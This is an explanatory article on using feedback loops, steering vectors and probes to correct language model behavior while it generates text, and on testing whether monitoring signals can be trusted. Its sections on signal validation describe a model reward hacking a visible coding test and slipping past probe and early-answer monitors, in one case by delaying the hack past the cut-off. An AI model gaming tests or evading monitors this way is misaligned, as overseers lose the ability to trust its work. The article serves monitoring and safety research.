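# Closed-loop feedback control for correcting language model behavior at inference time

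## Feedback loops and the parts of a language model they act on

Closed-loop feedback control corrects a language model's behavior while it generates text. A system measures some property of that behavior, such as how toxic the text is becoming, compares the measurement with a target, and uses the difference to set the next correction. The model's weights don't change. Engineers have used feedback control for decades to run aircraft, power grids and chemical plants. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that the same approach can work for language models. Engineers never had a complete account of how a jet engine behaves, they note, but could measure a few important quantities and correct them as the engine ran.

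### From a thermostat to a language model

A home heating system with a thermostat has every part of a feedback loop. The temperature the occupant chooses, say 20 °C, is the *setpoint*. A thermometer supplies the *feedback signal*. The *error* is the setpoint minus the measured value, so a reading of 17 °C gives an error of three degrees. The *controller* turns the error into a command, and the boiler, the *actuator*, carries it out. The house is the *plant*, the system under control. A *disturbance* is any outside influence on the temperature, such as an open window.

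Heating on a timer is *open loop* because the boiler runs from six until eight in the morning however warm the house is. This can work well if the weather hardly changes, but the timer can't compensate when someone leaves a window open. A *closed loop* measures the effect of its correction and adjusts the correction accordingly.

| Part | In the house | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The house | The model and the software that picks each word |
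| Setpoint | 20 °C | A target value, such as a toxicity score near zero |
| Feedback signal | Thermometer reading | A score computed from the model's internal state, a word's probability, or a classifier's verdict on the text |
| Controller | Rule for running the boiler | Rule that turns the error into a strength of correction |
| Actuator | Boiler | A change to the internal state or to the probabilities, or a fresh attempt at the text |
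| Disturbance | Open window | A provocative prompt, or an unlucky random choice of word |

### What a loop can read and change

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the *sampler*, draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

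To produce each token, a language model uses a stack of *layers*, often 32 in a model with eight billion parameters. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called its *activation*. Every layer adds its output to this list and passes on the running sum, which is called the *residual stream*. The list that leaves the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

The commonest way to intervene in the residual stream is to add a *steering vector*. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, give a standard recipe. They run the model on a set of harmless prompts and a set of toxic ones, record the activations at each layer *k*, and subtract one average from the other:

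*e_k* = (mean activation on harmless prompts) − (mean activation on toxic prompts)

Adding a multiple of *e_k* to an activation pushes it toward the harmless side. If *v_k* is *e_k* scaled to length one, the dot product of *v_k* with the current activation, called the feature strength, measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. Skifstad and colleagues set a target feature strength for each layer, proportional to the length of *e_k*, because activations differ in scale from layer to layer. The error is the target minus the measured feature strength. The method assumes that different concepts occupy nearly perpendicular directions. Where they do not, unrelated concepts also affect the feature strength.

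A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates a property from activations. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) train one for each layer from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, compress the averages to five dimensions, and fit a logistic regression that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They compress because a classifier with thousands of dimensions and only 64 examples can separate the two groups perfectly using noise. They average because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic. This is a compromise, since the probe is trained on whole sentences but then has to score single tokens.

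Other actuators act on the model's output rather than its activations. *Guided decoding* changes the next-token probabilities before sampling, for instance by lowering the probabilities of tokens that a separate scoring model rates poorly. *Resampling* discards a stretch of generated text and samples a replacement.

Researchers disagree about which of these arrangements count as feedback. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) classes prompting as open-loop control and activation steering as state feedback, although its steering formula adds a vector of constant strength. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) also treats standard steering methods as feedback controllers. Skifstad and colleagues, however, call the Nguyen group's own method, PID Steering, effectively open loop because it computes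 its control signals offline.

In most of these cases, a method is closed-loop if a different measurement during the run would have changed the next correction. A steering vector of constant strength fails this test. So does the schedule proposed in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), which steers strongly at the start of an answer and fades out later, because its strength follows the same curve whatever the model writes.

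### Four axes along which a loop can run

A feedback loop needs a sequence of steps so that it can measure at one step and correct at the next. Text generation has several such sequences, nested inside each other. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that one step of an outer process requires every inner process to run to completion.

The fastest loop runs from layer to layer within a single forward pass. The system reads the activation at one layer, with a probe or a dot product, and adds a correction before the next layer runs. It must do this before the sampler draws the token, so it can act at most once per layer. Readings from early layers may not be very informative. In an illustration by Amo Alonso and Pavone, a model is partway through the word "afternoon". Its prediction for the next token is still generic at layer 8 and is essentially "noon" only by layer 24.

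A token-to-token loop measures the text so far, or the activations and probabilities at the latest position, and changes the activations or probabilities that produce the next token. Each token is final once the sampler appends it, unless the system can roll the text back, and every later token depends on it. A correction made after a bad word can affect only the text after it. Very short answers may leave no chance for correction. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise Out, Bias In* that when the whole answer is one letter, an ordinary model exposes the probability of that letter only once, at the step that commits it.

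Diffusion language models relax this limit. Hashmi and colleagues study masked diffusion models, which start with an entirely blank response. On each pass, or *denoising step*, the model predicts a token for every blank position, and the sampler keeps some predictions and blanks out the rest. A feedback loop can measure the probability of a given answer at a still-blank position, then change the strength of a steering vector for the next pass.

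Feedback works well here because the effect of a given steering strength depends on the model's initial leaning and its sensitivity to the vector, and neither can be observed until steering begins. Once the sampler commits a token, that position can't change. In the main experiment by Hashmi and colleagues, who examine how an attacker could plant bias, a 32-token response runs for 64 steps, but the sampler commits one token at each of the first 32, so the controller's commands during the last 32 steps have no effect. Some other diffusion models revise the whole sequence at every step, so every position can change until the end.

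The slowest loop runs from draft to draft. A classifier, a set of software tests or a human reader judges a complete answer, and the system then changes the instructions, the strength of steering or just the random draw before the next attempt. The closest equivalent in Amo Alonso and Pavone's scheme is the interaction axis, on which the model acts, the world responds, and the response becomes part of the model's next input. An error can have worse consequences on that axis because a message to a user has already gone out, while a rejected draft is never released.

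Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, uses repeated runs of this sort to test how controllable a set of interventions is. The procedure applies the interventions to a batch of prompts, measures the average of a score such as sentiment, and subtracts that average from a target value. The controller then adjusts only the overall dose, keeping the layers and directions fixed. Zhang records how close the average gets to the target and how many evaluations that takes.

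These loops run at very different speeds. A 200-token draft from a 32-layer model involves 6,400 layer steps, so a layer-to-layer loop could act thousands of times before a draft-to-draft loop takes its first measurement. But the draft-to-draft loop measures the whole answer, including properties that no single token has, such as whether an argument is coherent.

### How loops misbehave

A loop is *stable* if it settles near the setpoint after a disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker creates an unstable loop, because each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder until the system howls.

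*Delay* is the time between a correction and its appearance in the measurement. In a shower with a long pipe, the water stays cold for several seconds after the bather turns the tap toward hot, and an impatient bather turns it further. A text classifier that needs a full sentence to produce a result adds the same kind of delay to a token-to-token loop. Delay makes the loop more prone to *overshoot*, where the measured quantity passes the setpoint before coming back, as when the shower gets too hot. If each correction overshoots in turn, the result is *oscillation*, and the water alternates between too hot and too cold.

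*Steady-state error* is the difference between the target and the actual value that remains after a feedback loop settles. A car with a simple cruise control set to 100 km/h may climb a long hill at a constant 97, because the controller adds throttle only while the car is below its set speed. Nguyen and colleagues show that steering a model in proportion to its current error leaves a steady-state error whenever a disturbance persists.

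*Observer noise* is random error in the measurement, as with a bathroom scale that gives a slightly different weight each time the same person steps on it. A scale that always reads one kilogram too high has a *bias*. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias.

*Saturation* occurs when the actuator can do no more, as when a radiator is fully open on a freezing night and the room is still at 16 °C. A steering vector can always be made longer, but past some strength it damages the text without improving the behavior. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* reports one such symptom under constant steering, in which the model repeats a single word over and over.

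### One steering vector, used both ways

To reduce toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied a steering vector to the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. The vector was built by contrasting the activations of toxic and non-toxic sentences. In the open-loop condition, they added it at the same strength to every token. In the closed-loop condition, the probe at each layer scored each token's activation and scaled the vector by that score, so a score of 0 left the activation unchanged and a score of 1 applied the full correction. The implicit setpoint is a toxicity score of 0. The loop is closed because each probe reads activations already steered at earlier layers. Where the earlier correction has worked, the score falls and the next correction is weaker.

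The unsteered model gave toxic continuations to 29.39% of a set of test prompts designed to provoke them. The fixed vector cut this to 14.19%, and the probe-scaled vector to 9.79%. Both vectors had to stay within the same limits on collateral damage. The model answered 73.05% of general knowledge questions correctly with the fixed vector and 73.02% with the probe-scaled vector, compared with 74.19% without steering.

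Feedback may not explain the whole improvement. The probe also leaves harmless tokens unsteered, so the other tokens can be steered more strongly before text quality drops. A system that took its scores from a parallel, unsteered pass would have the same advantage without feedback, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

Reacting to a measurement does not guarantee success either. Under the same limits, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a toxicity of 14.07% with CAST, an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off, compared with 4.51% with the fixed vector. CAST did better in later tests on newer models. *GAPS* (2026) found that both CAST and the probe-scaled method kept text more fluent than unconditional steering did at the same level of toxicity.

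Skifstad and colleagues compared feedback control toward an explicit setpoint with a method that fixes its vectors in advance, and the results varied by model. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, a simple feedback controller left 0.60% of continuations toxic, against 3.64% for the fixed vectors. On Llama 3, the two were level within the margin of error, at 0.66% and 0.72% respectively. On Gemma 2, the fixed vectors left fewer toxic continuations, 0.50% against 0.80%. A more complex controller, which also accounts for how later layers will transform each correction, reduced the rate to 0.18% or below on all three models.

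## Choosing what to measure and testing whether it can be trusted

A feedback loop holds its measurement at the setpoint, so it controls behavior only as well as the measurement tracks that behavior. If a thermostat's thermometer hangs beside the radiator, the loop will keep the thermometer at 20 °C while the bedrooms stay cold. For a language model, the loop's designer can choose among six kinds of signal to measure.

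| Signal | What it measures | Earliest reading | Extra cost | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | A property encoded in the activations | During the forward pass | Almost none | Loses accuracy on inputs unlike its training data |
| Token probability | How likely the model is to produce a given token | Before the sampler draws the token | None | Carries little information about broader properties |
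| Learned value estimate | The chance that a partial response will end well | After each step of reasoning | A pass through a scoring model | Too optimistic, especially on hard problems |
| External classifier | A property of the text | After a sentence or a whole draft | Up to one more run of a comparable model | Accepts plausible mistakes |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model writes down before answering | Before the answer | A second model to read it | May omit what actually led to the answer |
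| Self-report | The model's answer to a question about its own state | After an extra question | A short extra generation | The question changes the state |

Researchers usually evaluate such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Probes and token probabilities

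A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The simplest probe, a linear one trained only on short prompts, averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of attacks in very long ones, because a harmful sentence barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that scored every window of ten tokens and kept the highest score missed only 3.03% of the long attacks. It still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model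 had disguised.

Averaging also makes a token-by-token loop slower to react. After 500 tokens, a jump in one token's toxicity score moves the average for the whole response by only about 1/500 of that jump. Averaging over a short window of recent tokens lets the loop react sooner but filters out less observer noise.

Token probabilities require no extra computation and are available before each token is sampled. They suit behaviors that can be measured from a single token, such as which letter a model picks in a multiple-choice test. For a broader property, the designer can ask the model a yes-or-no question about its work and use the probability of "yes", but this takes an extra forward pass and requires the model to have already written something to evaluate.

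*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares how well a probe and a model's confidence predict whether the model's verdict on a program is right. Two open models wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. With Qwen3-Coder, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on the programming language it was trained on and 0.67 on others. The model's confidence in its verdict had an AUROC of 0.64 in both cases.

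A probe restricted to six dimensions of the activation fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Campos and colleagues had found those dimensions by swapping them between examples and checking that the verdicts swapped too. With the other model, gpt-oss-20b, the restricted probe had no reliable advantage. Confidence scored 0.54 there, barely better than guessing, so its stability is partly due to having little accuracy to lose.

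*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a better result for probes. A frozen probe detected when a model had mixed up which items in its prompt belonged together. When the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, the probe beat the model's own confidence on all six models tested, by 0.100 on average. When two of these changed at once, it still beat confidence on five of the six. However, these tests were all variations on one task. When Campos and colleagues moved from programming puzzles to practical tasks that call software libraries, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.55.

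### Value estimates and external classifiers

A *value function* gives the probability that a partly written response will end up acceptable if the model continues normally. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) estimate it for mathematics problems by having the model finish the same partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. This is too slow to repeat at every step of a loop, so designers train a network to predict the result. For this, many systems use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution.

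Ma and colleagues note that these models are often too optimistic. A model can have this fault and still rank solutions well because, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking intact while changing the probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a learned judge separated right from wrong answers to hard problems with an AUROC of 0.89, but it gave the answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. The judge had been calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not transfer to the hard problems.

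An error of that size matters when a system acts on the number. Suppose it wants a 99% chance that at least one of several drafts is correct. If each draft is correct with probability *p*, Ma and colleagues give the number of drafts it needs as

*N* = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.17, this rounds up to 25 drafts. A system that estimated *p* at 0.28 would stop at 15, and its real chance of success would be about 94%. A controller that subtracts the reading from a setpoint also depends on the level of the signal, so a good AUROC is not enough.

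External classifiers work on text alone, so they can score any model's output, but they need enough text to judge. The most flexible kind is a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, missed 6.06% of the attacks in long prompts, far fewer than the simple probe missed. It also wrongly flagged 14.09% of harmless questions about security.

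Combining the probe with the language model worked better than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases, and the language model handled the uncertain 8% or so. In a feedback loop, this arrangement would make the delay vary between readings. The study covers only users' prompts, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's own output to future work.

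Language models are weaker judges of technical correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it chose the right grade out of three 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either, so the material contained usable evidence.

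### What the model writes about itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which would give a loop time to act. Li and colleagues call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect the behavior in question.

One of their experiments shows how easily a test can mislead. They gave models factual questions with a hint that cited an authority, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning correctly identified when the hint had changed the answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment provides no evidence that the reasoning added anything.

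*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses stricter tests. In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees the model's answer and reasoning on one question and must guess its answer to a similar one. The score is how much better the predictor guesses with the reasoning than without it. In the monitorability test, the experimenters make a change that alters the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning must detect the change's influence. As the title indicates, training a model to reason more briefly does not always harm these properties, so a loop may be able to reduce this delay without losing the signal.

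Asking the model to rate its own state is simpler still. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and focus from 0 to 9 during 800 conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Asking the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

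The probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings before the question, even counting only the cases with a significant positive relationship, and 13.6% after it. Martorell and Bianchi removed each question from the conversation afterward so it could not affect later turns. A feedback loop could do the same, but the rating would still mostly reflect the state the question had produced.

Some models can report that someone has tampered with their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added vectors for particular concepts and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Models sometimes did, and the production models gave no false reports in 100 trials. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering small models merely made them more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The ability may be trainable,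 since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning let models detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. But a feedback loop must measure whether the behavior is now acceptable, and a model that can detect steering may not be able to report that.

### Four tests for a signal

Before closing the loop, a designer can put four questions to any of these signals, in this order:

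1. Does it vary at the position where the loop will read it?
2. Does it separate good from bad behavior on new data?
3. Does it stay accurate while the intervention is active?
4. Does an independent measure of behavior agree with it?

### A signal that varies where the loop reads it

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to write short Python programs. The reward depended on a single test that the model could see. A program could pass by returning the expected answer to that test without solving the problem, which is a form of *reward hacking*. They used further tests hidden from the model to identify such programs.

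Zhou and Tao trained a probe to detect hacking and penalized the model when the probe's score was high. The probe had an AUROC of 0.775 on saved programs, which was enough to pass their offline test. In all three training runs, however, its score stayed at about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step to the last. By the end, 95% to 97% of the programs were hacks, compared with 98% in a run with no monitor.

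The cause was the reading position. In the offline test, Zhou and Tao read the probe at the end of the program. During training, the software first appended a fixed exchange, "Did you respond truthfully?" and "Yes", and read the probe at the end of that exchange, where the score was always at its minimum.

This happened in training, where a penalty changes the model's weights. A runtime loop doesn't change the weights, but it could have the same fault, because the probe read nearly zero before training could have taught the model to evade it. If the setpoint is zero, a reading of 10⁻⁹ gives practically no error, so the controller applies no correction and its log looks like a success.

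To check for this, the designer can run a few dozen known good and bad responses through the actual loop, with the correction switched off, and look at the spread of the readings. The designer should repeat the check for each model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. On five of six models, a probe on the last token of the prompt worked best in the middle or later layers. On the sixth, Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron 3, the same kind of probe performed near chance in all but the first few layers.

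### Separating good from bad on new data

The new data should differ from the training data in the ways that real use will. Kramár and colleagues' simple probe would have looked adequate if they had tested it only on short prompts.

The test should also match the decision the loop has to make. When Campos and colleagues used their signals to predict whether a program was correct, most had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81 on unfamiliar programming languages. Much of this performance came from recognizing hard problems. When the signals had to rank programs written for the same problem, as a loop that picks the best of several drafts must do, their AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

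A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the behavior. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) choose examples that guard against this. Their data on *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user who is wrong, include many cases where the model agrees because the user is right. A probe that has learned only to recognize agreement will mislabel these as sycophancy. In one of their tests for deception, the honest and deceptive answers are identical word for word, and only the background instructions make one a lie.

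A probe can also be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. Li and colleagues used probes on a model's activations to detect whether its reasoning contained particular steps, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. Text classifiers did about as well, so the high scores were not evidence that the probes had found anything beyond what was in the text.

Zhou and Tao also tried using a language model to judge hacking, but it failed at this stage. It gave hacked programs an average suspicion score of 0.96 and honest ones 0.95, with an AUROC of 0.505.

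### Accuracy while the intervention is active

This is the hardest of the four tests because the intervention can change the reading directly, without changing the behavior. Let *h* be an activation and *w* the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length one. The probe's raw score is

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *b* is a constant. Steering adds *αv*, where *v* is a direction of length one and *α* is the strength. The new score is

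*s′* = *w* · (*h* + *αv*) + *b* = *s* + *α*(*w* · *v*)

If the system steers along the probe's own direction, then *v* = *w*. Since *w* · *w* = 1, the score changes by exactly *α*. Suppose a toxicity probe has a raw score of 3, which a logistic regression converts to a 95% probability of toxicity. Subtracting 6*w* brings the raw score to −3 and the probability to 5%. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model writes next. A controller could hit any target on the first attempt by setting *α* to the setpoint minus the current score, even if the correction had no effect on the text.

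A correction's effect on behavior depends on the later layers. For example, a small correction *αv* changes the log-probability of an insult as the next token by roughly *α*(*g* · *v*), where *g* is the gradient, a list of how sensitive that log-probability is to each number in the activation. A probe learns which activations accompany a behavior, but its training does not make its direction *w* resemble *g*. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites probe directions that detect signs of hallucination but fail to correct it.

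An edit can change a probe's output much more than it affects the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined directions that an automated search had picked out as important. Adding one unit of such a direction changes the probe's output by the probe's coefficient, by construction, but the effect on the model, calculated from gradients, was a few percent of that. Giving the probe additional inputs reversed the sign of the change it implied in 108 of 361 cases but did not alter the calculated effect on the model.

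*ContextEcho* (2026) studied how models drift away from their usual assistant manner in long coding sessions, and tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along a direction associated with that manner. As the steering strength increased, the activations moved toward the normal range, but a judge's score of the responses fell slightly, by 0.24. The experiment tested only four strengths, one of them zero, so it is weak evidence that steering made the behavior worse, but much better evidence that the activations moved toward normal without the behavior improving.

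Reading the probe at a later layer only partly solves the problem, because the steering vector remains in the residual stream and raises the score of any probe there that points in a similar direction.

Steering can also push activations outside the range the probe was trained on. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. Vectors scaled to the size of those changes had almost no effect, and the ones that worked were much larger. The training data for a probe trained on ordinary activations therefore probably included nothing like the steered ones.

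Some published checks do not show whether steering changed the model's behavior or only the measurement. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered models' choices in economic games and, as validation, showed that a probe's score at the steered layer moved to match. If the steering vector lies along the probe's direction, the score would have moved whatever the models chose. The choices themselves are better evidence. Similarly, the toxicity of the text is the better evidence for Skifstad and colleagues' controller, which steers along the direction it measures. The measured feature strength would approach its target even if the text stayed just as toxic.

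To run this test, the designer steers at several strengths, has a person or a separate system label the resulting text, and recalculates the signal's accuracy at each strength. The designer can avoid much of the problem by passing the generated text through an unsteered copy of the model and reading the probe there, so that any change in the score comes from the words. Martorell and Bianchi validated their probes in a similar way. They told the models to sound happy or sad, for example, and removed the instruction before reading the score. In a running loop, the extra pass through the unsteered copy would add computation and some delay.

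### An independent check on behavior

Zhou and Tao also trained models against two monitors that did vary. These monitors cut off the model's reasoning partway, had it answer immediately several times, and measured how often those answers matched its final one. Hacked answers tend to be settled early, so early agreement suggests hacking. Both passed the offline test, with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732.

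By the end of all six training runs, the median score was zero, and only the hidden tests showed which runs had gone wrong. Between 9% and 16% of the programs were hacks in three of the runs, compared with between 88% and 94% in the other three. The runs for each monitor differed only in their random seed. In one of the worst runs, all 128 sampled responses opened with the same kind of remark about reading the tests carefully, which delayed the hack until after the cut.

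Part of this is specific to the setup, where the penalty applied only to responses that settled on an answer earlier than others to the same problem, so delay was an easy way to avoid it. A runtime loop cannot train such habits into a model, but a loop that generates many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will also favor drafts that happen to score higher than they should.

An independent measure should therefore use neither the loop's probe nor the part of the text that the loop scores. It can be slow and expensive, since it runs during testing and not at every token. It also has errors. In *ContextEcho*, two language models graded the same responses from 0 to 3 and gave identical scores 61% of the time. The graders disagreed about whether one model had drifted when they had five responses per condition, but agreed that it had when they had 125.

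### Whether alignment has a setpoint

All four tests assume that someone can define good behavior. Critics of using control theory for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, doubt that anyone can. A controller needs a setpoint, and nobody has expressed human values as a number or built a sensor that shows how far a model is from them. The critics add that if such a sensor existed, developers could train the model directly on its readings and would not need a controller. Feedback cannot make up for a poor measurement, because the loop will hold the wrong quantity steady.

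The usual reply is to choose a smaller target with a definite setpoint and a usable sensor, such as the rate of toxic replies, the probability of a particular answer or the language of a response. The jet engines that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe also needed only a few measurable quantities. A loop is still useful after training because training improves behavior on average, but an unusual prompt or an unlucky sample can still make a single response go wrong, and a loop can correct that response as the model writes it. The sensor can be imperfect, but its reading has to rise and fall with the behavior over the loop's operating range for the correction to push in the right direction.

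This reply works for narrow behaviors, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point, since no one has shown that controlling many narrow quantities achieves alignment. Even a narrow target has to be the right one. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the visible test had an exact setpoint (a pass) and an error-free sensor. Without a monitor, the model ended up passing the visible test 98% of the time, but none of the 128 programs sampled at the end also passed the hidden tests.

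## Measuring how the model responds to an intervention

A good feedback signal measures how far the behavior is from the setpoint, but designing the controller also requires knowing how its actuator affects the behavior. If a small increase in steering changes the behavior more than the controller was designed for, the loop overshoots. If the steering vector has no effect on the behavior, the error remains no matter how much steering the controller applies. Control engineers usually measure this effect before closing the loop, by moving the actuator through its range by hand and recording how the plant responds.

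### A dose-response test

To measure the response to a steering vector *v*, the designer runs the same prompts while varying *α*, the strength at which the system adds *v*. The tested strengths include zero. At each strength, the designer scores the responses for the target behavior and for coherence, meaning whether the text is still usable. Scoring only the target behavior would be misleading. For example, a model that repeats one harmless word forever produces no insults, so it would get a good score from a toxicity classifier.

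Researchers measure coherence in different ways. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, on a million tokens of web pages. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) marks each response as coherent or not. Scoring whole responses helps because some models recover from steering partway through an answer.

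The designer then repeats the test with random vectors of the same length as *v*. A large enough push in any direction disturbs the model and may change the behavior, so only the effect beyond that of the random vectors is evidence about *v*. Pinto uses at least five random vectors for each case.

The doses have to cover the part of the range where the behavior changes. Pinto requires at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the halfway point of the effect between them. An earlier study by Pinto bunched its main doses near the top of the range, and only one of the 25 pairs of dose series in its data met the new rule.

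The usable range begins at the dose where *v* has a larger effect than the random vectors and ends where coherence falls below what the designer will accept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the upper end first, by raising the dose until the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or its output no longer depends on the prompt. Below that point, they choose the dose that produces the most target behavior while keeping cross-entropy within a limit. A feedback controller needs the whole range because it changes the dose as it runs.

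### The shape of the response

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out what the curve should look like in a simplified setting. They assumed that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that every context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the language model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference between the average activations for contexts that express the target concept and for contexts that don't.

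In this model, steering reweights the tokens. If *p*₀(*z*) is the probability of token *z* without steering, the steered probability is proportional to

*p*₀(*z*) · exp(*α* *M*(*z*))

*M*(*z*) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token *z* is after the first set of contexts than after the second. As the dose rises, a token gains probability as long as its *M* is above the current average. The average rises too, so most tokens gain for a while, peak and then decline. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. Eventually all the probability is on the few tokens with the highest *M*.

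Adding up the tokens of the target concept gives an S-shaped curve. If *x*(*α*) is the logarithm of the odds that the next token belongs to the concept, its probability is

*P*(*α*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*x*(*α*)/2)]

Suppose *x*(*α*) = *α* − 4 for some prompt. Raising the dose from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, while raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 increases it from 38% to 62%. A controller calibrated on the first range would overshoot badly in the second. Individual layers respond almost linearly to small edits, but the model's overall behavior does not over the full range of doses.

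The starting odds and the effect of each dose also depend on the prompt, so the same dose can fall on the flat part of one prompt's curve and the steep part of another's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that the dose should adapt to the prompt. A system could choose that dose once at the start, without feedback.

Near zero, the damage to the model's predictions grows with the square of the dose:

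increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ *Vα*²

*V* is the variance of *M* over the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. By this formula, damage grows with the square of the dose, so half the dose does a quarter of the damage. Varying the dose also does more damage than holding it constant at the same average. For example, alternating between doses of 0 and 2 does twice the damage of a constant dose of 1. A feedback controller has to make up for this extra damage by using large doses only where they help.

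Real transformers respond differently at very large doses because they rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing output probabilities. Once *αv* is much larger than everything else in the stream, only its direction remains after rescaling, so the next-token probabilities depend on *v* and no longer on the prompt. Increasing the dose further barely changes these probabilities, so cross-entropy stops rising.

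Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic, but their predictions held up well on eleven real models. They steered the models toward twelve traits and topics, including joy, sycophancy and mathematics, and had another model judge whether the sampled text showed the target. The curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. In every model, cross-entropy rose as the dose moved away from zero in either direction and leveled off at large doses.

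### Potency and efficacy

A dose that works in one setting may not work in another. Pinto steered six open models to refuse requests more or less often, both in ordinary chat and inside an *agent scaffold*, a longer prompt that gives the model tools and a format for using them. Pinto fitted each dose-response curve with a four-parameter logistic function, usually written

*R*(*α*) = *r*₀ + (*r*∞ − *r*₀) / (1 + (*m*/*α*)^*s*)

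The parameters are the starting level *r*₀, the final level *r*∞, the steepness *s* and the midpoint *m*, which is the dose that produces half the full effect. The midpoint measures *potency*, since a more potent vector achieves the same effect at a lower dose. *Coherent efficacy* is whether the output is still usable at that dose, which Pinto measures with a separate curve. A vector can be potent and still useless if the text becomes incoherent before the behavior changes.

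Studies of transfer often report a single number instead, which Pinto calls a gain ratio. It is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same dose. The table gives the midpoint and range of the ratios across doses for the five cases in which Pinto tested it.

| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
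| Qwen 2.5 7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |

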